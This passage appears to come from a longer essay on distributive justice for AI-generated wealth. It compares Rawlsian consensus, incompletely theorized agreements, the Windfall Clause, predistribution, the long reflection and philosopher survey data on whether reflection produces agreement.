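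Rawls distinguishes this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where they had to. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. The senator who is afraid of riots would fail, since he would drop the dividend as soon as the police could keep order without it. Rawls suspected utilitarians might fail too, because restricting some people's liberties could sometimes produce more total welfare, but he hoped they could join the consensus.

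Rawls added that agreement on a conception of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh the evidence about whether their institutions satisfy it. Two citizens may both accept that inequality must benefit the worst off, but if one trusts only economists who think an AI levy would stop investment, and the other trusts only economists who think it would not, their shared principle will not help them set the levy's rate.

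### Agreeing on the case in hand

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. He thinks this makes society more stable and lets people who differ show each other respect. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1996) includes the distribution of wealth among the disagreements that people can handle this way, and offers reasoning by analogy as an example of the method.

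For decades, the United States gave extra help to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. By analogy, legislators could agree that translators who lose their jobs to AI are in much the same position and should get the same help. One might believe that society should compensate people for bad luck, and another that people who have worked hard deserve support. They would not have to settle this, or even know that they disagreed.

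Rawls wanted people to agree on principles of justice for their main institutions, even if they had different reasons for holding them. Sunstein's legislators can disagree about the principles too, so they can agree on a policy much more easily, but their agreement gives less guidance in the next case. Suppose a freelance illustrator asks for the same help as the translators. The legislators must decide whether it matters that she never had a job to lose, and those who supported the translators for different reasons may disagree.

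Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes abstract agreements that leave the details unsettled. His examples are freedom of speech and equality under the law, which people can write into a constitution while disagreeing about what they require. A declaration that AI should benefit everyone would be an agreement of this sort, whereas a bill that sets a tax rate needs agreement on details.

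### Setting the philosophy aside

The Windfall Clause, a firm's promise to donate part of its AI profits if they become enormous, is designed so that people can support it for different reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could compensate people whom technology has made unemployable, raise overall welfare and reduce inequality, which many philosophers and much of the public consider bad in itself. They note that people across the political spectrum are more willing to help those who are out of work through no fault of their own. A firm might sign to improve its relations with its employees and the government.

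In a talk on the project in 2019, O'Keefe said that distributing the gains optimally "invokes deep questions of moral and political philosophy", which the project did not aim to answer. He hoped that colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, would help with them later. This is a sensible division of labour, because a lawyer can work out whether a company may bind itself to give money away without knowing who should receive it. But nobody can tell whether a distribution is optimal without some standard, and O'Keefe relies on the "common good principle" from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which holds that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. He then treats governments' tendency to spend taxes on their own voters as a disadvantage of taxation. Someone who thinks a government ought to put its own citizens first would see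 it as an advantage.

The firm's reason for signing also does badly on Rawls's test. The large payments come due only once the firm is extraordinarily rich, when it may least need anyone's goodwill. O'Keefe recognised this danger and suggested basing the clause in a country with a strong rule of law, but he did not expect the project to solve the problem of companies too powerful for the law to control.

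### Looking for a shared direction

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also try to stay neutral between moral theories, but they build neutrality into their method. They assume that machines will far exceed human mental abilities and be able to do almost all work, then ask how this would change what people with different values should want.

Suppose someone gives economic equality a certain importance, *X*, in today's politics. In the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligent AI would create, she should give it the importance *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). If *f* is simple, people with many different political views may all have reason to shift in the same direction. For example, *f* might add the same amount to every *X*, so that conservatives and socialists should both care more about equality than they do now. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector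 field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. They concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would be just a lookup table and the approach would achieve nothing.

They find several reasons to share the gains. One is that even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the danger from superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to have part of the benefit. Another is that nobody knows who will build such a system, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so most people would gain from agreeing now to share the gains, as a form of insurance.

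The third argument comes from abundance. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone on earth $40,000 a year, compared with about $530 in 2017. Generosity that is very expensive now could become almost free, so even people who care only slightly about strangers would have reason to support it. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They argue that in a rich enough world it might hardly matter whether a wealthy country gave away 0.1% or 10% of its income, as long as it gave something.

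This is a strong argument for a basic minimum, but it leaves open how much more should be shared. If a conservative's concern for equality rises from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale and a socialist's rises from 7 to 9, they disagree as much as before. The difference between sharing 0.1% and 10% would also matter to a luck egalitarian, who objects to inequalities people didn't choose even when everyone is comfortable, and to anyone who worries about what the owners could do with the rest.

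Growing wealth may not change the policy views of someone who gives a goal no weight at all. If wealth adds to the weight he gives it, his view will shift, but if wealth multiplies that weight, it stays at zero. The argument from abundance is closer to multiplication, as an example from Bostrom and colleagues shows. A planner who cares a little about animals will discourage factory farming once the country is rich enough, but a planner who doesn't care at all never will. Similarly, a strict libertarian might give generously to charity and still think that poverty gives the state no right to tax anyone, in which case growth would not change his view of an AI levy.

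The method is also less neutral than it sounds. Bostrom and colleagues aim to be neutral between views and interests that are common among "influential actors", and the girl in Azerbaijan is not one of them. Her share depends on whether influential people care about fairness or expect to need insurance themselves.

### Whether the five arguments are a consensus

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the most ambitious claim of agreement. They give five arguments for universal benefit, based on human rights, beneficence, luck of birth, common knowledge and the world economy, and write that these achieve a "striking convergence" and form an overlapping consensus.

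Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement among people whose doctrines conflict. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments do not conflict, and one person could accept them all. The two authors expect many readers to do something like that, since they describe the arguments as supporting the claim jointly. Having several compatible arguments helps someone who is unsure which is sound, because the conclusion could still hold if one or two of them failed. But that doesn't show that people who now reject the conclusion would come to accept it.

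The arguments are also a selected group. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set out to defend universal benefit, so they collected arguments in its favour. They replaced act consequentialism with a milder duty of beneficence partly because they wanted a claim that a wide audience could accept. They say openly that their list is incomplete and that opponents could appeal to an inventor's special right to the rewards of her invention. Because the arguments were chosen for supporting universal benefit, their agreement is not much evidence that moral arguments in general support it.

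Rawls faced a similar suspicion that an overlapping consensus makes philosophy "political" in the wrong way, by fitting principles to whatever existing factions will accept. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), he answered that philosophers should work out a conception of justice from ideas implicit in democratic life, without adjusting it to win over particular doctrines, and only then see who can support it. A fair test of universal benefit would likewise include doctrines that its supporters would not have picked.

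It would probably pass with some of them. Pope Leo reached a similar conclusion from the belief that God gave the earth to everyone, a belief that most of the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite do not rely on. It would have more trouble with people who think that justice applies mostly within a country's borders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel in support of a minimal duty to people threatened with starvation. But in the same article, Nagel argued that the fuller duties of distributive justice hold only between people who live under the same state. Someone who agrees with him could accept the argument from human rights but reject both the argument from luck of birth and the one from the world economy. The five arguments are therefore less independent than they look, because one belief about borders can defeat several of them.

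People who accept all five still agree on rather little, because the conclusion leaves the amount open. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list considerations that should affect the amount, including how much need remains, how much the technology could do about it, who contributed and whether states are doing their fair share. A person who cares mainly about need will weigh these differently from one who cares mainly about contribution. The conclusion also doesn't settle whether governments or companies should pay, or whether anyone may force them to. In Sunstein's terms, it is an agreement on an abstract formulation, which could open a treaty but would leave negotiators to write the rest.

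### One dividend, five theories

A specific policy gives a better test. Suppose that AI companies earn $5 trillion a year in profits and that governments agree to tax those profits at 10%. Shared equally among 10 billion people, the revenue would give each person a dividend of $50 a year. Suppose also that governments announce the tax well in advance and that at 10% it hardly affects what companies build. We can then compare this plan with having no dividend under each of the five theories that recur in the debate (which are not Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments).

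A utilitarian would support transferring $50 from a wealthy shareholder to someone who lives on $3 a day. The money would raise her annual income of about $1,095 by more than 4%, and she would probably gain far more well-being than the shareholder would lose.

A luck egalitarian would support the plan too. Shareholders in AI companies are mostly well-off people in rich countries, so the plan would slightly narrow a gap that depends largely on where people were born.

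A sufficientarian would support it as long as some people still had too little. She would see no point in giving $50 to a dentist, but no injustice either, since the shareholders who paid would still have enough.

A follower of Rawls's difference principle would support the policy if she applied the principle to the whole world, as Beitz and Caney do, because the poorest people would be better off. If she applied the principle only to her own society, as Rawls did, she might object. If the companies were all American, the same $500 billion would pay each American more than $1,300, which would do more for the poorest Americans than $50.

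A strict libertarian would reject it because he thinks the profits belong to the shareholders unless someone can show a past injustice that calls for redress. On his view, the state has no right to take 10% or even 1%. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that Nozick's argument about public goods concerned obligations that others may enforce. A company might have a duty of fairness to share its profits even if it would be wrong to force it to. The libertarian could accept that and praise a company that paid the same $50 under a Windfall Clause. All five could then support the payment, though it would depend on companies agreeing to make it.

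Four of the five theories support the tax if the only alternative is nothing. But none of the five ranks the universal dividend first, because supporters of those four would rather spend the same money on $500 a year for each of the poorest billion people. The utilitarian would prefer this because the money would go where it does the most good. The luck egalitarian, the sufficientarian and the follower of Rawls who applies his theory worldwide would prefer it because it gives more to the unluckiest, the neediest and the worst off.

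There are practical reasons to keep the universal plan anyway. Governments cannot easily identify the poorest billion people, and voters may protect a payment they receive themselves. The argument from common knowledge also favours paying everyone, if everyone counts as a contributor. But people who accept the plan as a compromise will keep trying to change it, so on Rawls's test their agreement is closer to a truce than to an overlapping consensus. That test may be too strict for a tax. Rawls was concerned mainly with the basic structure of a society, and legislatures change tax rates all the time without anyone thinking the constitution has failed. Sunstein's more modest standard suits a $50 dividend better.

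### Raising the amount

If profits stayed the same, a 50% tax would pay everyone $250 a year and a 90% tax would pay $450. Suppose instead that higher taxes reduce profits. At 50%, companies build somewhat less and the world grows more slowly, but the poorest still end up with more than they would at 10%. At 90%, investors stop funding new models, and within a few years the dividend falls below $50. These effects are assumptions, chosen to show where the theories disagree.

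| Theory | $50 (10% tax) | $250 (50% tax) | $450 (90% tax, later under $50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Supports | Depends on how much growth is lost | Rejects |
| Difference principle, worldwide | Supports | Supports | Rejects |
| Luck egalitarianism | Supports | Supports | Divided |
| Sufficientarianism | Supports | Sees no need to go this high | Rejects |
| Strict libertarianism | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

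How much the sufficientarian wants to share depends on what she counts as enough. If enough is $3 a day and the poorest people live on $2.50, they are $182.50 a year short. She has no reason to want a dividend above about $183, and she has a reason to oppose one because it would slow growth. If enough means a decent school and a hospital nearby, she would want to share much more.

The utilitarian might stop before or after her, because the utilitarian counts everyone's losses, including those of future people who would have been richer if growth had continued. Someone who applies Rawls's principle worldwide continues as long as the poorest benefit, even if everyone else loses more than the poorest gain.

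Luck egalitarians have reasons both for and against the highest tax. It would make the world more equal by making the owners poorer, and some luck egalitarians would see something good in that even though nobody would be better off. But most also care how well people live. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that luck egalitarianism may entitle people to what they gain through voluntary effort and skill, so a 90% tax would probably take some income that the theory treats as fairly earned.

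Even a 100% tax could fund only $500 per person. The $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues imagine depends on an economy many times larger. In that economy the theories would agree on more, because a small tax could meet every basic need. Until then, a larger dividend requires a higher tax, and each increase risks losing a supporter.

### Whether one objector can block it

People who look for policies that everyone can accept must decide how to handle libertarian objections. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, starts from the principle that respect for people as free and equal requires the state to justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. He argues that this principle tilts towards classical liberalism, with its strong property rights and limited government, although many philosophers think it supports generous redistribution. If each person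 may reject a law that seems to her worse than having no law on the matter, those who object most to coercion will set the limit on taxes. Gaus does not think the principle rules out more egalitarian arrangements.

*A Theory of Justice* can lead in the same direction. According to *A Rawlsian Case for Libertarianism*, the philosopher John Tomasi keeps that book's framework but adds economic freedoms to its basic liberties. Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over the difference principle, so under Tomasi's version a heavy tax on AI companies would have to respect the owners' economic freedom before anyone considered its effect on the poorest.

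The difficulty for Gaus is deciding what counts as having no law. Even without an AI tax, the companies' profits depend on contract and patent laws, which are coercive too. A woman in Malawi who cannot afford a medicine that AI helped to discover could object to the patent that keeps the price high, and her objection seems no less reasonable than the shareholder's objection to the tax. If both can block the laws they reject, they will block the tax and also the laws that make the profits possible. Allowing only the shareholder to do so assumes that property comes first, which is what Rawls and Nozick disagreed about.

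## Whether to decide before the gains arrive or leave the question open

Most of the gains from advanced AI have not arrived, so people who can't agree on how to divide them could put the decision off. Some writers think delay would be a serious and possibly irreversible mistake, because ordinary people will have less power to demand a share once AI can do their work. Others think the largest decisions should wait, because people who make them now may make their own moral errors permanent.

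### How people could lose the power to insist

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) set out the argument that the public could lose power once owners no longer need workers. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because owners did need them. Industry needed people who could read, and cities brought them close enough together to organise. If the government refused them the vote, they could strike. But an owner whose robots do all the work loses nothing when people stop working. The public would then receive payments only as long as the owners and the government chose to make them.

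Huang and Manning add that governments also need workers, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, the government would be supporting its citizens rather than relying on them. Huang and Manning reverse the old American slogan to "no representation without taxation". If they are right, by the time philosophers agree on a fair division, nobody with the power to carry it out may have a reason to do so.

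Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Rich people who cheat on their taxes face penalties from a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because they would face the same penalties. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

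The elderly are not a very close comparison, though. Most of them used to work, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. Robot owners do not expect to become unemployed workers. Payments to disabled and destitute people are better evidence. They have also lasted, but rich countries spend much less on them than on pensions. Trammell and Ho accept that people may reasonably want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy. They point out that the argument for relying on that cooperation would also justify relying on a custom of philanthropy among robot owners, and they know of nobody who proposes that.

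### Promising early and paying late

The Collective Intelligence Project shares O'Keefe's worry that a firm rich enough to owe money under the Windfall Clause could overturn its promise or ignore it.

The same essay understates what the clause would raise. It puts the donation of a firm whose profits equalled 10% of gross world product at about 1.81% of those profits. Under the illustrative rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, the firm would owe

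(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 9) = 1.809% of gross world product,

which is about 18% of its profits. The objection about power survives this correction, because the firm would still keep more than 8% of everything the world produces in a year.

Collective Intelligence Project also points out that governments have acted against very powerful companies before. In the 1970s the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of just under 2% of the country's GDP, and the government later broke it up. The British Crown took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. Collective Intelligence Project infers that governments would probably stop a company before it reached the windfall level. If so, late action can work, though it might be harder for a government that relied on one company's AI to run its army and collect its taxes.

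Norway asserted its rights early, when Esso first tapped oil off its coast in 1967, and it now taxes oil at 78%, as Huang and Manning recount. A government that wants a share of AI profits may have less to bargain with, because an AI company that leaves can take its model with it, while an oil company has to leave the oil behind.

### Spreading ownership beforehand

Predistribution is meant to avoid this problem by giving people assets and skills while they can still insist on them. Huang and Manning trace the idea to Rawls, who preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which many people own productive capital, to a welfare state that tops up incomes but leaves wealth concentrated. Their proposals include internet access, training and cheaper AI tools for poor countries, and shares in automated trucking companies for the drivers those companies replace. They also count a basic income as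 predistribution if it starts early enough for people to invest the money in themselves before AI disrupts their work.

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital itself. The table follows their order, from least control to most, and adds an obvious way people could lose what they had.

| Proposal | What people control | How they could lose it |
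|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms | The government cuts the payment, or firms move abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares that the state holds and votes for them | The state misuses the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends wherever the firm moves | People sell, or the state seizes the shares |
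| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Their own machines, which they can shut down | Somebody disables the switches |

A kill switch would restore something like the power to strike, since people could stop the machines as they once stopped work. Trammell and Ho admit the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They also say control has more than one dimension, since a democratic fund that votes its shares aggressively might give people more influence over a company than millions of small shareholders would have.

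People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, so the state needs a reason to make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho suggest that many would save too little because they are used to living on their wages. A large fund could also invest more cheaply than individuals can. Their most important reason is that concentrated control harms everybody, so a person who spends her whole payment instead of buying shares slightly increases the risk to her neighbours as well as to herself.

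People who are given shares may not keep them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this case to show how badly early deals can turn out.

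Training has a different weakness. It helps people earn a living only if AI leaves them work to do. Huang and Manning reply that if AI did everything, people could still own shares in it or delegate work to it. In that case, ownership would matter much more than skills.

They also argue that modest early investments can shift more resources over time than later redistribution. This is doubtful for shares. If investors already expect an AI company to earn trillions, its share price reflects that, so a government that buys early gets no bargain unless it foresees more growth than they do. The better reason to act early is political, since a government that could pass a levy now might not be able to in fifteen years.

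### Power before moral theory

Political realists think political theory should begin with power and order and bring in moral principles later, if at all. Bernard Williams defended a version of this view in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory". He thought the first question in politics was how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation, and that a society has to keep answering it. In his view, a legitimate state must keep order and also offer each person under its power a justification that makes sense to them. People's acceptance of that justification does not count if the state's own power produced it.

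Williams was writing about states, but his last condition applies well to AI companies. Suppose that in 2045 most people say the owners of AI deserve their fortunes. If those people depend on the owners for their income and get most of their information from the owners' chatbots, their agreement is poor evidence that the arrangement is legitimate. On this view, a society that wants an honest debate about fair shares has to stop a few owners from gaining that much power over the people debating.

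In *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008), Raymond Geuss rejected the idea that politics is applied ethics. He wanted theorists to ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. He also stressed timing, because political actors have to choose which good to pursue first, and doing one thing now may rule out another later. Someone who followed Geuss would worry less about whether an equal dividend is fairest than about who could enforce any dividend in twenty years.

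Realism supports spreading power early, but it does not settle how much anyone should receive. A country could be orderly and free of domination with an annual dividend of $500 or $5,000. Williams's demand that power make sense to each person looks like a moral principle, although he denied that it came from a morality prior to politics. A realist also has to ask who would pass the early law. If AI companies are already rich enough to block Sanders' bill, a realist may recommend something smaller that could pass.

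### The long reflection

The case for waiting comes mainly from Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who helped to found effective altruism. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described a future in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then spends a long time working out what is valuable, and only then sets about achieving it. He and MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that it might involve 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years (Torges 2026, *How long is the long reflection?*).

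The reason for so much patience is value lock-in, which happens when one set of values becomes so dominant that it lasts indefinitely. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that people should make as much moral progress as possible before any such point. He adds that if the whole world adopted one value system, those values would face much less pressure to change. Earlier generations were often confident about arrangements that now look appalling, and the present one is probably making mistakes too.

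A settlement about money could also last too long. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that superintelligent AI will make iron-clad contracts possible. If such a contract permanently divided the gains among a few countries, people born later could not get out of it, even if everyone came to think it unjust.

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill suggests that a society can, without first deciding which future is best, aim for viatopia, a state from which it could reach almost any good future. He compares this to a teenager who does not know what to do with her life but can still get a good education, which keeps her options open. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take. Its ingredients could include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and institutions that help better arguments win over time. MacAskill rejects designing a perfect society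 now, but he also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time would not be enough.

The decisions MacAskill most wants to postpone are much bigger than a tax rate. *how to make the future better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting what countries and companies may claim there. Congress can change a dividend next year, but a rule that gave star systems to whoever arrived first might be permanent. So the argument for a long reflection doesn't count against paying everyone $50 a year. Postponing the division of space would itself take early action, since somebody would have to agree on the restrictions and enforce them.

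### Whether people could really wait

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection, sustain it or use it to discover the best future. Keeping the great questions open for centuries would require an authority strong enough to stop every country and company from taking irreversible steps, and that authority might entrench its own values. The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 post. The topic page *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum raises the objection that making the world safe and reflecting on values may not be separate stages, since the rules that prevent a catastrophe will already favour some values over others.

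Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) attacks the theory of lock-in itself. MacAskill's argument depends on the claims that society is fairly easy to shape now, that people can shape future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to later rigidity. The post calls all three contentious. It also accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Democrats in Walzer's tradition would share that complaint, although keeping options open presumes less authority than choosing for everyone.

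AI might shorten the wait. In an essay published by Forethought, Torges reports that some people now take seriously a long reflection of weeks or months, because they expect AI to speed up moral thinking along with everything else. He thinks they have confused learning, which AI can speed up enormously, with changing what one values, which happens at a human pace. Suppose an AI simulated a thousand years of a shareholder's moral thinking and reported that she would end up wanting to give her shares away. She would have learned the conclusion without becoming someone who accepted it. Torges adds that obeying such future selves would let them decide the whole future, and that after thousands of years of reflection they might seem very alien to the people who had to live with their choices.

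### Reflecting or bargaining

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less hopeful about reflection than the early talk of a 10,000-year debate might suggest. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible, and they think it unlikely that most people would come to share the right values and act on them. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people would not want to follow it even if they discovered it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

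They put more hope in a minority who come to hold the right values and then trade with everyone else. If most people want a comfortable life of a familiar kind and a few are utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, on a smaller scale, companies that cared most about their freedom to build could accept a higher tax in return for faster permits.

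Such trade works best between people who want different things. Two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade can also go wrong if one side makes threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources.

While people are fairly poor, many would settle for comfort and security and leave resources they don't care about to others. Once they are rich, they may still want more of the same things others want, which would make a bargain harder. The result also depends on how much power each party has and what each would get if the talks failed.

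Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome because, if only a few people have any power, the right values are less likely to be represented and everyone else has little to trade. Supporters of predistribution also fear concentrated power, but they worry about the incomes and political influence of people alive now, while Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about what humanity eventually does with its resources.

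### Agreements that cannot wait

The March 2026 paper from Forethought argues that some agreements are possible only while people do not know how things will turn out, much as a homeowner can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens. The paper's main example is a race between the United States and China, in which each has an even chance of gaining control of nearly everything. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser would get 1.

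Suppose each government cares about multiples, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. Economists represent this with a logarithm. The race is then worth

0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

to each government, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because log₁₀(100) is also 2. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each of them 5,000, which is fifty times as much. But once one government thought it had a 95% chance of winning, the race would be worth about 3.8 to it and an equal split only about 3.7, so it would refuse. The chance of an equal division disappears at roughly 92%.

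The figures are invented, and a government that cared mainly about beating its rival would value the outcomes differently. No higher authority could enforce the agreement, so the stronger side might break it later. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace so that neither could overpower the other, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. The proposal's author is unsure whether such methods would work.

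Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, claims that deals made before anyone knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. This is true only for the parties to the deal. Malawi has no chance of winning the race, so neither of the two leading powers would gain by insuring against a Malawian victory. An early agreement between those two powers could prevent a global monopoly and still leave out most of humanity.

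### What delay costs, and whom

Until someone decides how to share the gains, the first owners keep what they have, reinvest it and become harder to tax. They probably wouldn't give much of it away voluntarily. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5% return.

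Most of the harm from waiting falls on people in need. If a $50 annual dividend started ten years late, someone living on $3 a day would lose $500, nearly half of a year's income. A government could invest the money and pay her more later, but only if it had collected it. And a larger payment ten years later would not undo the harm to a child whose growth had been stunted by hunger.

Early action can also entrench a poor principle. Huang and Manning praise the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning American soldiers education, business loans and help with buying homes, and note that descendants of those who bought homes after the war still benefit from the wealth. But local officials and banks shut many Black veterans out of the housing benefits, so the advantage this gave white veterans' families has lasted too.

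An AI fund for Americans alone could go wrong in the same way. Once some 340 million people received a yearly dividend, a politician who wanted to share half of it with poorer countries would be asking voters to accept a smaller payment. The fund would protect Americans against the owners of AI, but it would also give them a reason to oppose a fairer division worldwide.

### Spreading power now and settling the shares later

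The two views are compatible if early policy prevents a few people from gaining control while leaving later generations free to change who gets what. This is difficult because making a policy harder for powerful opponents to repeal also makes it harder to correct when people find a moral mistake in it. For example, a Congress that depends on AI companies could easily abolish a dividend that is easy to amend, but making the dividend impossible to amend would also prevent anyone from extending it to Malawi.

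One answer is to make public ownership harder to change than the payments. A law could require a large majority to sell the public's shares or give up their voting rights, while letting an ordinary majority decide each year who receives the dividends. Congress could also leave part of the income unassigned and invest it until people had thought longer about what they owe to foreigners or to future generations.

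Forethought considers similar safeguards for private deals. Nobody could sign away more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, and a court or an AI arbiter could cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time. The cap is more dependable, because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge what was unwise. For agreements between countries, the paper cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But when terms are fixed, a country that has grown stronger can demand better ones at the review, and countries may race to gain strength before it.

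Spreading ownership early is also easier to correct than leaving it concentrated. If people later concluded that Nozick was right, they could return the shares to the investors or their heirs, with compensation. But after thirty years of concentrated ownership, people who concluded that he was wrong would need the cooperation of owners who had strong reasons, and perhaps the means, to refuse.

A strict libertarian would object that the levy that created the fund was theft, even if the government later gave everything back. He can fairly say that such a policy does not leave the question entirely open. But leaving the shares with their current owners would not leave it entirely open either, because those owners would use the votes and the profits in the meantime.

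## Does reflection bring people closer to agreement on fair shares?

Several positions on how to share the gains from AI depend on a guess about what happens when people think harder about justice. Those who want moral argument to decide expect it to rule out at least some answers. Those who seek an overlapping consensus hope that informed people will find common ground. MacAskill wants humanity to take its time over the largest decisions because he hopes reflection will improve them. Researchers have tested parts of this guess on academics, students and volunteers.

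Their studies can show whether people reach the same answer, whether their choices become less selfish, and whether they stick to an answer once it costs them money. But the studies cannot show whether the answer is correct, because a group could agree unselfishly for years on a division that wrongs someone outside it.

### Philosophers after years of practice

If reflection brought people closer to agreement, professional philosophers should agree more than most people do. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a survey sent in late 2009 to 1,972 members of 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of these, 931 completed it. One of the 30 questions offered a choice between egalitarianism, libertarianism and communitarianism, which puts more weight than the other two on the shared life and values of a community. Egalitarianism got 34.8%,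 communitarianism 14.3% and libertarianism 9.9%. The remaining 41% gave other answers, such as that they accepted more than one view, rejected all three or didn't know the subject well enough.

A second round of the survey in 2020 went to a broader group, and 1,785 philosophers completed it. This time 44% chose egalitarianism, 27% communitarianism and 13% libertarianism. Most of the apparent move towards agreement on egalitarianism since 2009 comes from a change in how the organisers counted. The 2020 percentages leave out everyone who skipped the question or felt unfamiliar with it. Including them, as the 2009 figures did, lowers egalitarianism to about 38%, and some of that 38% also picked another view.

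Even 44% support for egalitarianism would give a government little guidance, because a respondent who chose it might accept Rawls's difference principle, luck egalitarianism or something vaguer. In the same round, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, but neither preference determines who should receive an AI dividend or whether any of the money should go abroad.

The organisers also compared the answers of people who took part in both rounds. Most views gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals in eleven years, though net figures don't show when people changed their minds in opposite directions. The comparison leaves out the question on political philosophy but covers moral theory, where agreement shrank, if anything, after another decade of reading, teaching and argument. In 2009, 29% of these philosophers chose consequentialism, 23% chose deontology,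 which stresses duties, and 16% chose virtue ethics, which stresses character. By 2020 the figures were 24%, 21% and 19%, and more people than before chose either none of the three or more than one.

Where philosophers do lean one way, reflection may not be the reason. Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, surveyed 794 people in the field in several countries and found that 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates. Studying philosophy might make people more left-wing, but left-wing people might also be more likely to study philosophy and stay in it. The same question arises more sharply in the philosophy of religion. Among those who gave a definite answer in 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would conclude that careful study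 of the arguments leads most people to God, since believers have an obvious reason to take up the subject. They should be equally cautious about treating the popularity of egalitarianism among philosophers as the considered judgement of experts.

Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a popular view in philosophy is likely to be true. They note that people often take agreement among scientists as strong evidence, on climate change for instance, but that philosophers' views may converge less over time. They also asked philosophers to predict the results of the 2009 survey, and the predictions were typically quite inaccurate. So a philosopher who tells a legislator what "most of us" think about justice could easily be wrong about what other philosophers believe.

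In a 2020 survey, about 70% of the philosophers who answered a question about disagreement thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, two people could spend the rest of their lives thinking about how to share the gains from AI, make no mistakes, and still disagree.

### Whether training steadies a judgement

Singer and Lohmar argued that people trained in moral reasoning should judge better than untrained people. Their critics can test part of this claim without knowing the right answers, because a good judge should not change her mind when the same questions come in a different order or the same choice is described in different words. Earlier experiments had shown that ordinary people change their minds in both cases, and some philosophers replied that experts would not. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply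 the expertise defence.

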